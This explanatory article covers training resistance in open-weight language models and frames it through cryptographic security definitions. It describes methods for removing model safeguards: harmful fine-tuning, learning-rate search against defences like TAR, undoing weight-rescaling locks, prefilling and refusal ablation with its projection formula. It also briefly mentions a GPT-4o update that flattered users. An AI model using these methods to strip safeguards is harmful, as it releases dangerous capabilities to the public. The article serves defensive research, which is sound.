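# Computational and information-theoretic guarantees for training resistance

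## What does it mean for a model to resist training?

A machine-learning model resists training if training it further towards an unwanted behaviour fails or takes a lot of resources. Researchers call this property training resistance, tamper resistance, model locking or non-fine-tunability. It matters most for models that anyone can download, because their developers have hardly any other influence over how people use them.

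A guarantee of training resistance is a mathematical bound on how well an attacker can do. An information-theoretic guarantee holds whatever computing power the attacker has, while a computational guarantee holds only against attackers with limited computing power, and its proof usually assumes that some problem is hard to solve. Cryptographers have worked with both kinds for decades. To apply either to a trained model, we first have to define what the attacker does and what counts as success.

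### How training puts safeguards in and takes them out

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers inside it, called weights. In a language model, the function takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $f_\theta$ for the function. Training needs a dataset $D$ of inputs $x_i$ with wanted outputs $y_i$, and a loss, a number that is large when the model's outputs are far from the wanted ones:

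$$\mathcal{L}_D(\theta) = \frac{e_1(\theta) + e_2(\theta) + \dots + e_N(\theta)}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, and $e_i(\theta)$ measures how far the model's output on $x_i$ lies from $y_i$.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each update moves the weights a little the other way:

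$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_D(\theta_t).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Pretraining repeats this step over trillions of words and word fragments. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure but starts from pretrained weights and runs on a much smaller dataset, typically at a tiny fraction of the cost.

Developers use fine-tuning to install safeguards, for example by training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. The refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's other capabilities, and further fine-tuning can change any of those weights. Anyone who has the weights can therefore fine-tune the model on examples of compliance to undo the refusal. Often the weights need to change very little, because the safeguard training taught the model to refuse without removing its ability to answer.

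Removing a model's safeguards can take very little fine-tuning. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) removed the safeguard of a small language model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, within 10 fine-tuning steps. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) cites a case in which less than $200 of fine-tuning on a single graphics card cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to roughly one percent.

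Whether an outsider can do this freely depends on how the developer releases the model. People can use a closed model only through the developer's interface, which the developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Filters shipped with the weights don't help much either, because users can switch them off.

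No defence tested so far has reliably stopped attackers from removing a model's safeguards. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, five of them variants with published defences built in, trying 40 settings for each pairing of attack and model. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied. On every model, at least one attack pushed this score above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a general-ability test by no more than 10%. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, and that defenders can only hope to make doing so onerous. The useful question is therefore how much work a defence creates for an attacker.

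### The game between defender and attacker

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin et al., 2026) describes a setup that can be framed well as a game. The defender applies a locking mechanism to a pretrained model $f$, possibly using private information $s$, and publishes the resulting model $g$. The attacker downloads $g$, chooses a task $T$, and wins by training $g$ to a target performance $p$ within a budget.

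The game must restrict both the defender and the attacker. The defender's model $g$ must perform nearly as well as $f$, meaning that its loss on any ordinary task exceeds $f$'s by less than a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, the defender could publish random numbers as weights, which would resist any attack but be useless. The attacker's budget must be far below what it would take to pretrain a comparable model or to distill one by training a new model to copy $g$'s outputs. An attacker who could do either would not need the locked weights.

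There are two common ways to keep score. The first is the hitting time, the number of updates an attack needs to reach its target. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define it for an attack protocol $\mathcal{A}$, which fixes the optimiser, the step sizes, the weights the attacker trains and any random sampling:

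$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \inf\{t \ge 0 : \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[\mathcal{L}_D(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\}.$$

The hitting time is the first update at which the loss on the attacker's dataset, averaged over the randomness in the attack, is at most $\epsilon$. If that never happens, the hitting time is infinite.

Even for a model with a single weight $\theta$, the number of updates an attacker needs depends heavily on $\mathcal{A}$. Let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$, where $y$ is the value the attacker wants. Each gradient update with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error by $1-\eta$, and therefore the loss by $(1-\eta)^2$. Starting from the same released model, cutting the loss a hundredfold takes 22 updates at a learning rate of 0.1, 4 at 0.5, and 1 at 1.

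The dependence is just as strong in real models. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues attacked a version of Llama-3.1-8B protected by TAR, a defence that trains the model against simulated tampering. Their target was 60% accuracy on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the model was still at 31% after 510 steps, so anyone who tried only that rate would have reported a strong defence. At $10^{-5}$, it passed the target in about 66 steps.

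Gradient descent can't always take very large steps, because the loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others, and a step that suits a gentle direction overshoots in a steep one. If the curvature along a direction is $a$, an update with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the error there by $1-\eta a$, and once $\eta a$ exceeds 2 the error grows with every step. Suppose a model has two directions, with curvature 10,000 and 1. The learning rate has to stay below 0.0002, and at 0.0001 the gentle direction needs about 23,000 updates to shrink its error tenfold. If both directions had curvature 1, a single update at a learning rate of 1 would remove the error entirely. A defender who could raise the curvature without altering the model's outputs would therefore slow down plain gradient descent, and several locking methods build on this.

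The second score is the locking factor, which Sakamoto and colleagues define through cost. The adaptation cost of a model is the price of the cheapest strategy that reaches the target:

$$C_T(g \to p) = \min_{\mathcal{A}} C(\mathcal{A}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{perf}_T(\mathcal{A}(g)) \ge p.$$

The defence has locking factor $\kappa > 1$ if, for every task and every target,

$$C_T(g \to p) \ge \kappa \cdot C_T(f \to p).$$

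The compute needed to adapt a model is measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. If adapting the ordinary model takes 10 GPU-hours, a locking factor of 6 means that adapting the locked one takes at least 60. The total includes failed trials. If an attacker runs 40 short experiments to find a good learning rate, all 40 count, even if the run that finally works is only a hundred steps long.

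The two scores can diverge. A defence that makes each update slower raises the locking factor without changing the hitting time. Conversely, an attacker might drastically cut the number of updates with one low-compute edit to the weights before training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues count only the updates after such preprocessing, so a claim about total compute has to account for the preprocessing separately.

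Neither score handles sharing well. The locking factor compares one adaptation with another, but a single attacker can unlock the model once and post the result for others to use without repeating the work. Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the one-off recovery as a separate attack. The worry is realistic, since stripped versions of open models circulate on the same public repositories as the originals, according to the Combating Terrorism Center article. For a defender trying to keep a capability out of circulation, what matters is therefore how difficult the unlocking is for the first competent attacker.

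### Four things a guarantee must state

To be provable, a claim that a model resists fine-tuning must specify a class of attackers, the resources they have, what counts as success, and a bound. Without any one of these, the claim becomes empty or false. An example is that no attacker who runs plain gradient descent on a given dataset, at any learning rate, brings the loss below 0.5 in fewer than 1,000 updates. The two scores specify these four parts differently.

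| | Hitting-time bound (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues) | Locking factor (Sakamoto and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Class of attackers | Every protocol in a listed family | Every strategy an attacker could actually carry out |
| Resources | The full weights and an attack dataset | The full weights, knowledge of the method, and a budget far below the price of a new model |
| Success event | Average loss on the attack dataset reaches $\epsilon$ | Performance on the task reaches $p$ |
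| Bound | A minimum number of updates | A minimum multiple of the original cost |

Cryptographers usually bound something else, the attacker's chance of success, and ask that it shrink to a negligible amount as keys get longer.

The strength of a resistance guarantee depends mostly on the class of attackers it covers. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues distinguish an attack-relative certificate, which covers one fixed protocol, from a robust one, which must hold for the fastest attack in a family. A robust certificate for a wider family is harder to prove but more useful. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial steps, while the best figure from outside testers is several hundred. This gap is roughly what one would expect if the designers had tested their defences against narrow families of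 attacks and the outside testers had searched for weaknesses.

### Why the attacker knows the method

Should the class of attackers include those who know exactly how the defence works? For ciphers, cryptographers decided long ago that it should. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, the second of which was that a system should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon expressed the same assumption as "the enemy knows the system." *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the rule in its modern form, which is that the security of a system must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else as public.

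Sakamoto and colleagues apply the rule to locked models. They assume the attacker has the published weights, knows the locking mechanism, and lacks only the private information $s$. Without this assumption, a defense could seem secure even if anyone who knew the mechanism could undo it. For example, in some networks a defender can divide one layer's weights by 1,000 and multiply the next layer's by 1,000, which leaves the outputs identical but makes fine-tuning erratic. An attacker who knows the trick can compare the size of the weights across layers, scale them back, and train as usual.

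The case for Kerckhoffs's principle is stronger for open-weight models than for ciphers. An army can replace a cipher when it learns that the enemy has worked it out, but a developer cannot replace a file that thousands of people have already copied, so a secret about the method has to hold for as long as anyone still wants the model. Developers can also keep less secret. The recipient of an encrypted message has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, whereas a published model has to run for everyone, including attackers, so it must work without $s$, whatever $s$ is.

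### With and without an adversary

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless customer-service records can unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. Hossain and colleagues call this accidental tampering and distinguish it from malicious tampering, where the goal is to remove the safeguard.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues use the same difference to distinguish two kinds of guarantee. In the safety regime there is no adversary, and the defender wants to prevent accidental misuse and make safeguards harder to disable by mistake. In the security regime the defender faces motivated attackers with varying skill and money. The company in the example above will use a standard optimiser at ordinary settings, and if training goes badly it will probably pick another model. A bound that covers only standard training is therefore useful to it. An attacker in the security regime reads the paper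 that describes the defence and looks for whatever the proof left out.

The same method can pass in the first regime and fail in the second. The same researchers prove that their method can slow ordinary training by as much as the defender likes, but also that an attacker who understands it can restore the original speed by making the model larger. They recommend such methods against accidents and low-budget attackers, and expect them to do little against a state that wants a weapon. Developers who advertise "provable" resistance without naming the regime omit what readers most need to know.

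### Attacks that involve no training

Defenders should define the success event as carefully as the class of attackers, because they can prove a true bound on the wrong event. Suppose a developer has shown that no fine-tuning attack brings the loss on a set of harmful requests below the target in under a million updates. An attacker who wants harmful answers still has ways to get them without updating the model.

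One such attack is prefilling. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so a person running it on their own machine can write the first words of a compliant answer and have the model finish it. Another attack is refusal ablation, or abliteration. In many models, refusing corresponds largely to one direction $r$ in the internal representation $h$, the long list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. With $r$ scaled to length 1, the attacker replaces $h$ by $h - (h\cdot r)\,r$, which removes only the component along $r$. The attacker can do this while the model runs or build the same subtraction permanently into the weights, in both cases without gradient descent.

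Two ICML 2026 papers tested such attacks on models with safeguards. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model made safer during pretraining, a small Llama model with a "self-destructive" safeguard, and Qwen3.5-9B. One set of attacks combined prefilling with malicious instructions, and another ablated refusals. Safeguards designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning were still brittle, and harmful responses rose substantially. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, abliteration and prefilling raised attack success on defended models from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. The low end of that range suggests that some defences offer incidental protection, although a model at the high end is close to having no safeguard.

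None of this refutes a bound on hitting time, because the bound concerns how $\theta$ changes under training, and a prompt doesn't change $\theta$. It does show that a model that is hard to fine-tune isn't necessarily hard to misuse.

How much that failure matters depends on what the developer wants to prevent. Prompts and edited representations mostly bring out abilities that a model already has. If the model never learned the dangerous material, the attacker has to supply it, either in the prompt or through training, and the resources that training requires are then a real obstacle. But when a model has learned the material and only refuses requests for it, a guarantee about fine-tuning covers just one of several ways to extract it, and usually not the easiest.

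## How does security against efficient attackers differ from security against all attackers?

A guarantee that covered every way of getting a capability out of a model would require that the released weights give no help with it. Cryptographers define "no help" precisely by comparing an encrypted message with random noise. If an attacker can't tell the two apart, the encrypted message is no more useful to them than noise, whatever they planned to do with it.

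### Three kinds of indistinguishability

Take two random sources, $X$ and $Y$, whose outputs come from the same finite set. A distinguisher $D$ is a procedure that receives one output, without knowing its source, and answers 1 or 0. Its advantage is the difference in how often it answers 1:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(D) = \left|\Pr[D(X)=1] - \Pr[D(Y)=1]\right|.$$

If a fair coin flip determines the source, a distinguisher with advantage $a$ can identify it with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a}{2}$. The distinguisher does no better than guessing when $a = 0$ and is always right when $a = 1$.

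The sources are perfectly indistinguishable if $\Pr[X=z] = \Pr[Y=z]$ for every output $z$. Every distinguisher then has advantage 0, even one with unlimited time and full knowledge of how both sources work.

Statistical indistinguishability allows a small difference, which the total variation distance measures:

$$\Delta(X,Y) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z \left|\Pr[X=z]-\Pr[Y=z]\right|.$$

The distance ranges from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with no outputs in common. It equals the highest advantage any distinguisher can reach, because the best strategy is to answer 1 on exactly those outputs that $X$ produces more often than $Y$ does. Two sources are statistically indistinguishable if $\Delta(X,Y) \le \varepsilon$ for some tiny $\varepsilon$, so an attacker's advantage can't exceed $\varepsilon$ however much computing power it has.

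That limit applies to a single output, but attackers often see many. For example, the distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time is 0.01, so after one flip an attacker can identify the coin 50.5% of the time. After 10,000 flips, an attacker who guesses "biased" if there are more than 5,050 heads will be right about 84% of the time.

Perfect and statistical indistinguishability are information-theoretic because they hold against all distinguishers, whereas computational indistinguishability holds only against efficient ones. The computational definition uses a security parameter $n$, such as the length of a key, and a pair of sources $X_n$ and $Y_n$ for each value of $n$. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if every distinguisher that runs in polynomial time has an advantage that is negligible in $n$. The definition limits only the distinguisher's running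 time, so it also covers algorithms that nobody has thought of yet.

### Why polynomial time goes with negligible advantage

A polynomial-time attacker takes at most about $n^d$ steps for some fixed $d$. A function $\mu(n)$ is negligible if it eventually drops below one over every polynomial, which is the definition that Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026), in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, a course at MIT, give their students. Written out, for every $c > 0$ there is an $N$ such that

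$$\mu(n) < \frac{1}{n^{c}} \quad \text{for all } n > N.$$

For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible. It is smaller than $n^{-10}$ from $n = 59$ on and smaller than $n^{-100}$ from about $n = 1{,}000$ on. By contrast, $n^{-100}$ is tiny but not negligible, because $n^{-101}$ is smaller.

The definitions of polynomial time and negligible probability work together because repeating an attack polynomially many times keeps its chance of success negligible. If one attempt works with probability $\mu(n)$ and a polynomial-time attacker makes at most $n^d$ attempts, the chance that any of them works is at most $n^d\mu(n)$. Since $\mu$ is negligible, for every $c$ it eventually falls below $n^{-(c+d)}$, which puts the product below $n^{-c}$, so the total is negligible too. If the definition instead allowed a success rate of $1/n^2$, an attacker could make $n^2$ independent attempts and succeed about 63%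 of the time.

Polynomial running times also stay polynomial when programs are combined. A program that takes $n^2$ steps and calls an $n^3$-step subroutine at each one takes about $n^5$ steps in total. Security proofs depend on this property because they build one attacker out of another. If "efficient" meant "at most $n^3$ steps", the attacker that a proof constructs could easily exceed the limit, and the proof would fail.

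A non-negligible advantage, however, is useful to an attacker. The attacker with the biased coin had an advantage of $1/100$ and needed around $100^2$ flips to become fairly confident. Similarly, an advantage of $n^{-c}$ takes around $n^{2c}$ fresh samples to amplify, which is still a polynomial number.

### The one-time pad and the price of perfect secrecy

Some ciphers are secure against everyone. In 1949 Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, called a cipher perfectly secret if intercepting the encrypted message leaves the probability of every possible message exactly where it was. The one-time pad, which Shannon knew as the Vernam system, achieves this. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message, and the sender combines the two bit by bit, flipping each message bit where the key has a 1:

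$$C = M \oplus K.$$

With the key 0110, the message 1011 becomes 1101. An attacker who tries all 16 possible keys on 1101 gets each of the 16 four-bit messages once, and has no reason to prefer one over another. More computing power would not help, because the attacker has already tried every key.

The drawback is the length of the key, and Shannon proved that no perfectly secret cipher can avoid it. Under any one key, different messages must give different ciphertexts, or the receiver couldn't decrypt them, so there are at least as many ciphertexts as messages. Perfect secrecy requires that every message could have produced each ciphertext, since otherwise an interception would rule some messages out. Turning a single message into different ciphertexts takes different keys. So there must be at least as many keys as messages, and a cipher for arbitrary messages of $\ell$ bits needs a key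 of at least $\ell$ bits. A 16-gigabyte file of model weights would need a 16-gigabyte key, which the sender could never safely use again. Shannon thought perfect systems suited correspondence "between the highest levels of command", or cases with very few possible messages, such as a yes or no, which one random bit can hide.

Relaxing perfect secrecy to statistical secrecy hardly reduces the key length required. An attacker with unlimited time can decrypt a ciphertext under every key and check whether a message $m$ is among the results. If the sender encrypted $m$, it always is. If the sender encrypted something else and $m$ is a random message, it appears with probability at most the number of keys divided by the number of messages. With a key one bit shorter than the message, that probability is at most one half, so the attacker can tell some pair of messages apart with an advantage of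 at least 0.5. With a key ten bits shorter, the advantage is at least 0.999.

Shannon used the Caesar cipher to illustrate how a short key limits secrecy. The cipher shifts every letter by the same number of places, so it has just 26 keys. One intercepted letter reveals nothing, because any letter could stand for any other. For a text beginning "creases", four candidates were still fairly likely after three letters, two after four, and only the right one after five. A cipher that scrambles the whole alphabet has about $4 \times 10^{26}$ keys, yet roughly 30 letters of English are enough to determine the message.

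A problem can have only one possible solution and still be hard to solve. Computational security is the theory of how much work finding the solution takes. Shannon separated "theoretical secrecy", where the enemy has unlimited time and manpower, from "practical secrecy", and pointed out that two ciphers with the same number of keys can take vastly different amounts of work to solve.

### Stretching a short key

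A pseudorandom generator is an efficient, deterministic function $G$ that stretches a short random seed into a longer string. Its outputs must be computationally indistinguishable from truly random strings of the same length. Suppose that $G$ turns $n$ bits into $2n$. There are $2^n$ seeds and therefore at most $2^n$ outputs, but there are $2^{2n}$ strings of length $2n$. The outputs make up at most this fraction of them:

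$$\frac{2^n}{2^{2n}} = 2^{-n}.$$

For $n = 10$, at most 1,024 of the 1,048,576 possible strings are outputs of $G$.

An attacker with unlimited time can distinguish outputs of $G$ from random strings. Given a string $z$, they run $G$ on every seed and answer 1 if any seed produces $z$. They always answer 1 on a genuine output of $G$, and do so on a random string with probability at most $2^{-n}$. Their advantage is therefore at least $1 - 2^{-n}$, which is above 0.999 for a ten-bit seed.

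The generator's outputs and random strings are therefore almost as far apart in total variation distance as two sources can be. The protection depends entirely on how much computation the search takes and on the assumption that nobody has a much better method. An attacker restricted to polynomial time can't try $2^n$ seeds, and for $n = 128$ the search could take $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ runs of $G$.

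A sender who makes this assumption can encrypt a $2n$-bit message as $C = M \oplus G(s)$, using a key $s$ half as long as Shannon's theorem requires. The theorem still holds, so an attacker with unlimited computing power can break this cipher, and the sender relies on there being no such attacker.

Goldwasser and Micali (1984) introduced the modern definition of security against efficient attackers in *Probabilistic Encryption*. They saw that an encryption can leak too much even if attackers can't recover the message. In a card game over the telephone, for example, an encryption that hides each card but reveals its colour ruins the game. They therefore required that anything an attacker can efficiently compute about a message from its encryption, the attacker could also efficiently compute without the encryption. They called this semantic security and described it as a polynomially bounded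 version of Shannon's perfect secrecy.

A second definition, polynomial security, is easier to test. It requires that no efficient attacker can find two messages whose encryptions they can tell apart. Goldwasser and Micali proved that any system meeting this definition is semantically secure, and the converse also holds. Proving polynomial security therefore rules out every other way of efficiently extracting information about messages from their ciphertexts.

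### How a reduction works

Cryptographers can't rule out infinitely many algorithms one by one, so they prove security against efficient attackers with a reduction, which turns any successful attack on a scheme into a successful attack on the assumption behind it. The cipher $C = M \oplus G(s)$ is a good example.

Suppose that an efficient attacker $A$ can choose two messages $m_0$ and $m_1$ and tell their encryptions apart with advantage $\delta$. We can use $A$ to build a distinguisher $D$ that attacks the generator. $D$ receives a string $z$, which is either an output of $G$ or truly random, and proceeds as follows:

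1. Run $A$ until it produces the messages $m_0$ and $m_1$.
2. Flip a fair coin to pick one of them, $m_b$.
3. Give $A$ the ciphertext $m_b \oplus z$ and let it guess $b$.
4. Answer 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

If $z$ is truly random, the ciphertext comes from a one-time pad, and $A$ guesses correctly exactly half the time. If $z$ came from $G$, then $A$ faces the cipher it knows how to attack and guesses correctly with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\delta}{2}$. The difference is $D$'s advantage:

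$$\mathrm{Adv}(D) = \left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\delta}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

$D$ takes only slightly longer to run than $A$. If $A$ runs in polynomial time and $\delta$ isn't negligible, then $D$ is an efficient distinguisher with a non-negligible advantage against $G$, so $G$ is not a pseudorandom generator. Therefore, if $G$ is a pseudorandom generator, no such $A$ exists. The argument doesn't depend on how $A$ works, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented.

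Many reductions lose more than a factor of two. Goldwasser and Micali's cipher encrypts each bit separately, turning a 0 into a square modulo a product of two large primes and a 1 into a non-square. They assumed that people who don't know the primes can't efficiently tell the squares from the non-squares. To prove the cipher secure, they imagined an eavesdropper's program that outputs 1 more often on encryptions of one message than on those of another, say 70% of the time against 60%. If the messages differ in 1,000 bits, changing one into the other a bit at a time takes 1,000 steps. The rate changes by 10 percentage points in total, so at least one step must change it by 0.01 points or more. The messages before and after that step differ in a single bit, so an attacker can put an unknown encrypted bit in that position, run the program, and guess the bit slightly better than chance.

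The eavesdropper's advantage has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.0001. Because the message length is polynomial in $n$, a non-negligible advantage stays non-negligible, so the asymptotic proof holds.

### What such proofs leave unproved

The reduction above is rigorous, but its conclusion assumes that $G$ is a pseudorandom generator. Proving this without further assumptions would also prove that P differs from NP, settling one of the biggest open questions in mathematics. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. NP is the class whose "yes" answers come with evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Is $z$ an output of $G$?" belongs to NP because an algorithm given the seed can run $G$ and compare the result with $z$. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could answer this question for every $z$. It would have the same advantage as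 the unlimited attacker, at least $1 - 2^{-n}$, so no pseudorandom generator could exist.

The reverse doesn't follow, because P differs from NP as long as some problems in NP are hard in the worst case, whereas a generator has to resist attack on nearly every random seed. Cryptographers therefore assume something stronger, usually that one-way functions exist, which anyone can compute quickly but no polynomial-time algorithm can invert with more than negligible probability. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan describe how one-way functions alone give pseudorandom generators, which give pseudorandom functions (keyed functions that efficient attackers can't tell from random ones), which give secure encryption.

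In 1984 Goldwasser and Micali acknowledged that complexity theorists hadn't proved even a modest lower bound for a single natural NP-complete problem, one of the hardest problems in NP. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The proof shows that calculating the permanent, a function of an $n \times n$ matrix, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications, as Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

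P versus NP itself is still open, and experts disagree about how soon it will be resolved. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote after that result that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime. He argues that a proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and that researchers can't yet explain why neural networks work as well as they do.

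For someone relying on a particular cipher, the more immediate risk is that the assumption behind it fails. Aaronson expects some of the algorithms now emerging to break cryptosystems in use. A milder case is already public. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic used unreleased models to find a theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two encryption standards, with no danger to anyone's data today. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan call reductions "win-win", because either the scheme is secure or someone has learned to solve a famous problem. But the second outcome is little help to a developer who has published weights relying on the assumption and can't take them back, a risk that information-theoretic guarantees avoid.

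### Asymptotic and concrete statements

Polynomial time and negligible advantage are asymptotic concepts. They describe how running time and advantage behave as $n$ grows without limit, and they don't constrain either at any particular $n$. For example, a function that equals 1 up to $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $2^{-n}$ after that is negligible, but a scheme that gave attackers that advantage would provide no security at any key length people use.

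The gap can also make an attack look far worse than it is. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with a faster algorithm. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer's memory can hold a larger input. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers people already use. A proof that P equals NP might be just as harmless. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards institute NIST, told Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked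 math secrets*, that such a proof would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

A concrete statement puts numbers on everything: no attacker running in time $t$ has advantage above $\varepsilon$. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, the full version of a 1997 conference paper, developed this approach for encryption with a shared key. They define a scheme's advantage function as the highest advantage of any attacker with given resources:

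$$\mathrm{Adv}(t, q, \sigma) = \max_{A} \mathrm{Adv}(A).$$

Here $t$ is the attacker's running time, $q$ the number of encryptions they can request, and $\sigma$ the total number of bits in those encryptions. Bellare and colleagues count these separately because genuine encryptions are usually harder for an attacker to get than computing time. The same distinction makes sense for attacks on a model, where a shortage of good training examples may limit an attacker more than a shortage of graphics cards.

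Concrete analysis can separate schemes that look identical asymptotically. Bellare and colleagues compared two ways of encrypting long messages with a pseudorandom function that has $l$-bit inputs and $L$-bit outputs. Both use the function's outputs as a pad. Counter mode steps through the inputs in order and never uses one twice, while a variant called XOR starts each message at a random input. If an attacker's advantage against the function itself is at most $\varepsilon'$, then

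$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\mathrm{counter}} \le 2\varepsilon', \qquad \mathrm{Adv}_{\mathrm{XOR}} \le 2\varepsilon' + \frac{\sigma(q-1)}{L\,2^{l}}.$$

The extra term reflects the risk that two messages land on overlapping inputs and share part of a pad. With 64-bit inputs and outputs, and about a million messages of 1,024 blocks each, the term is roughly 1 in 16,000. With 128 times as many messages it reaches 1, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. Both schemes are asymptotically secure, but only one is safe for a server that encrypts many messages.

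The guarantee against efficient attackers also depends on how tight the reduction is. Goldwasser and Micali's argument divides the attacker's advantage by the length of the message. To guarantee an advantage below $2^{-40}$ for a message of about a million ($2^{20}$) bits, a user has to assume that nobody can guess a single encrypted bit with an advantage above about $2^{-60}$. According to Bellare and colleagues, the loss from an inefficient reduction comes "in either assurance or running time", because making up for it requires a longer key and a slower cipher.

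### Why a trained network needs the concrete form

Llama-3.1-8B has no security parameter that its developer could increase until attacks become infeasible, as one would lengthen a key. An attack on one particular file takes a fixed number of operations, so "polynomial in $n$" is meaningless and only that number matters. A guarantee for such a model has to use concrete limits, for example that no attacker with under 10,000 GPU-hours and under 100,000 training examples has more than a 1% chance of reaching 60% accuracy on a test of hazardous biology.

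Even a concrete bound can't be taken directly from cryptography, because the possible attackers include a program that already stores an unlocked model of the same ability and only has to print it. Ciphers have two defenses against such programs. The user draws a random key after the attacker's program is fixed, so the program can't contain the key. Bellare and colleagues also count the program's length towards its running time, so storing a table of every key would make the running time too long. These defenses give a model little protection, because the attacker wants a capable model, which doesn't depend on the defender's secret, and printing a 16-gigabyte model takes fewer operations than one ordinary fine-tuning update.

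No lock on a model's weights can therefore meet a bound that covers every program in existence. The bound has to count the attacker's work in finding or training the program, as well as in running it. The locking factor comes close to this because it includes failed trials.

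## When is a negligible advantage small enough in practice?

An attacker's advantage is small enough if it stays small after all the attempts that anyone will ever make. Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$, and attackers make $N$ attempts in total. The chance that at least one succeeds is never more than $N\varepsilon$, and if the attempts are independent it is exactly

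$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds about 63% of the time, and at least one of 500 succeeds more than 99% of the time. When the chance per attempt is $2^{-128}$, the probability that any of $2^{60}$ attempts succeeds is at most $2^{-68}$, or about 1 in $3 \times 10^{20}$. A million machines, each making a million attempts a second, would need about two weeks to make $2^{60}$ attempts.

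A negligible advantage could take either value at the key length someone actually uses, so defenders need the number itself.

Limiting an attack to a 1% chance of success is a weak guarantee for a locked model. Suppose a fine-tuning attack depends on the random order of the training examples and works in 1% of runs. An attacker then needs 100 runs on average. If each run takes 10 GPU-hours, the attack takes about 1,000 GPU-hours, so the defence is about as useful as one that makes every attack a hundred times slower.

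Repeating a run doesn't help if it always fails for the same reason, such as a badly chosen learning rate. But different attackers will choose different rates. If each of 100 attackers has an independent 1% chance of finding a recipe that works, there is again a 63% chance that somebody finds one, and that person can post the unlocked weights for everyone else.

### Counting security in bits

Cryptographers measure the strength of a scheme in bits. A scheme has $k$ bits of security if every known attack that runs for time $t$ and succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ satisfies, at least roughly,

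$$\frac{t}{\varepsilon} \ge 2^k.$$

Dividing an attack's running time by its success probability makes quick guesses and long searches comparable. Suppose no attack on a cipher with a random 128-bit key is faster than trying keys. A single guess takes one step and succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$, while searching half the keys takes $2^{127}$ steps and succeeds half the time. The ratio is $2^{128}$ in both cases.

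AI training runs give a sense of how many operations it takes to search all 128-bit keys. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under $10^{26}$ operations, which is about $2^{86}$. If testing a key took only one operation, trying every key would take as many operations as 3.4 trillion runs of that size, and an attacker with the compute for one run would succeed with probability of roughly $2^{-42}$. The real probability is lower because testing a key means running the whole cipher.

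A locking factor also converts to bits if we take its base-2 logarithm. A factor of 6 is 2.6 bits, a factor of 1,000 is about 10 bits, and a factor of a million is about 20 bits.

### How the margin runs out

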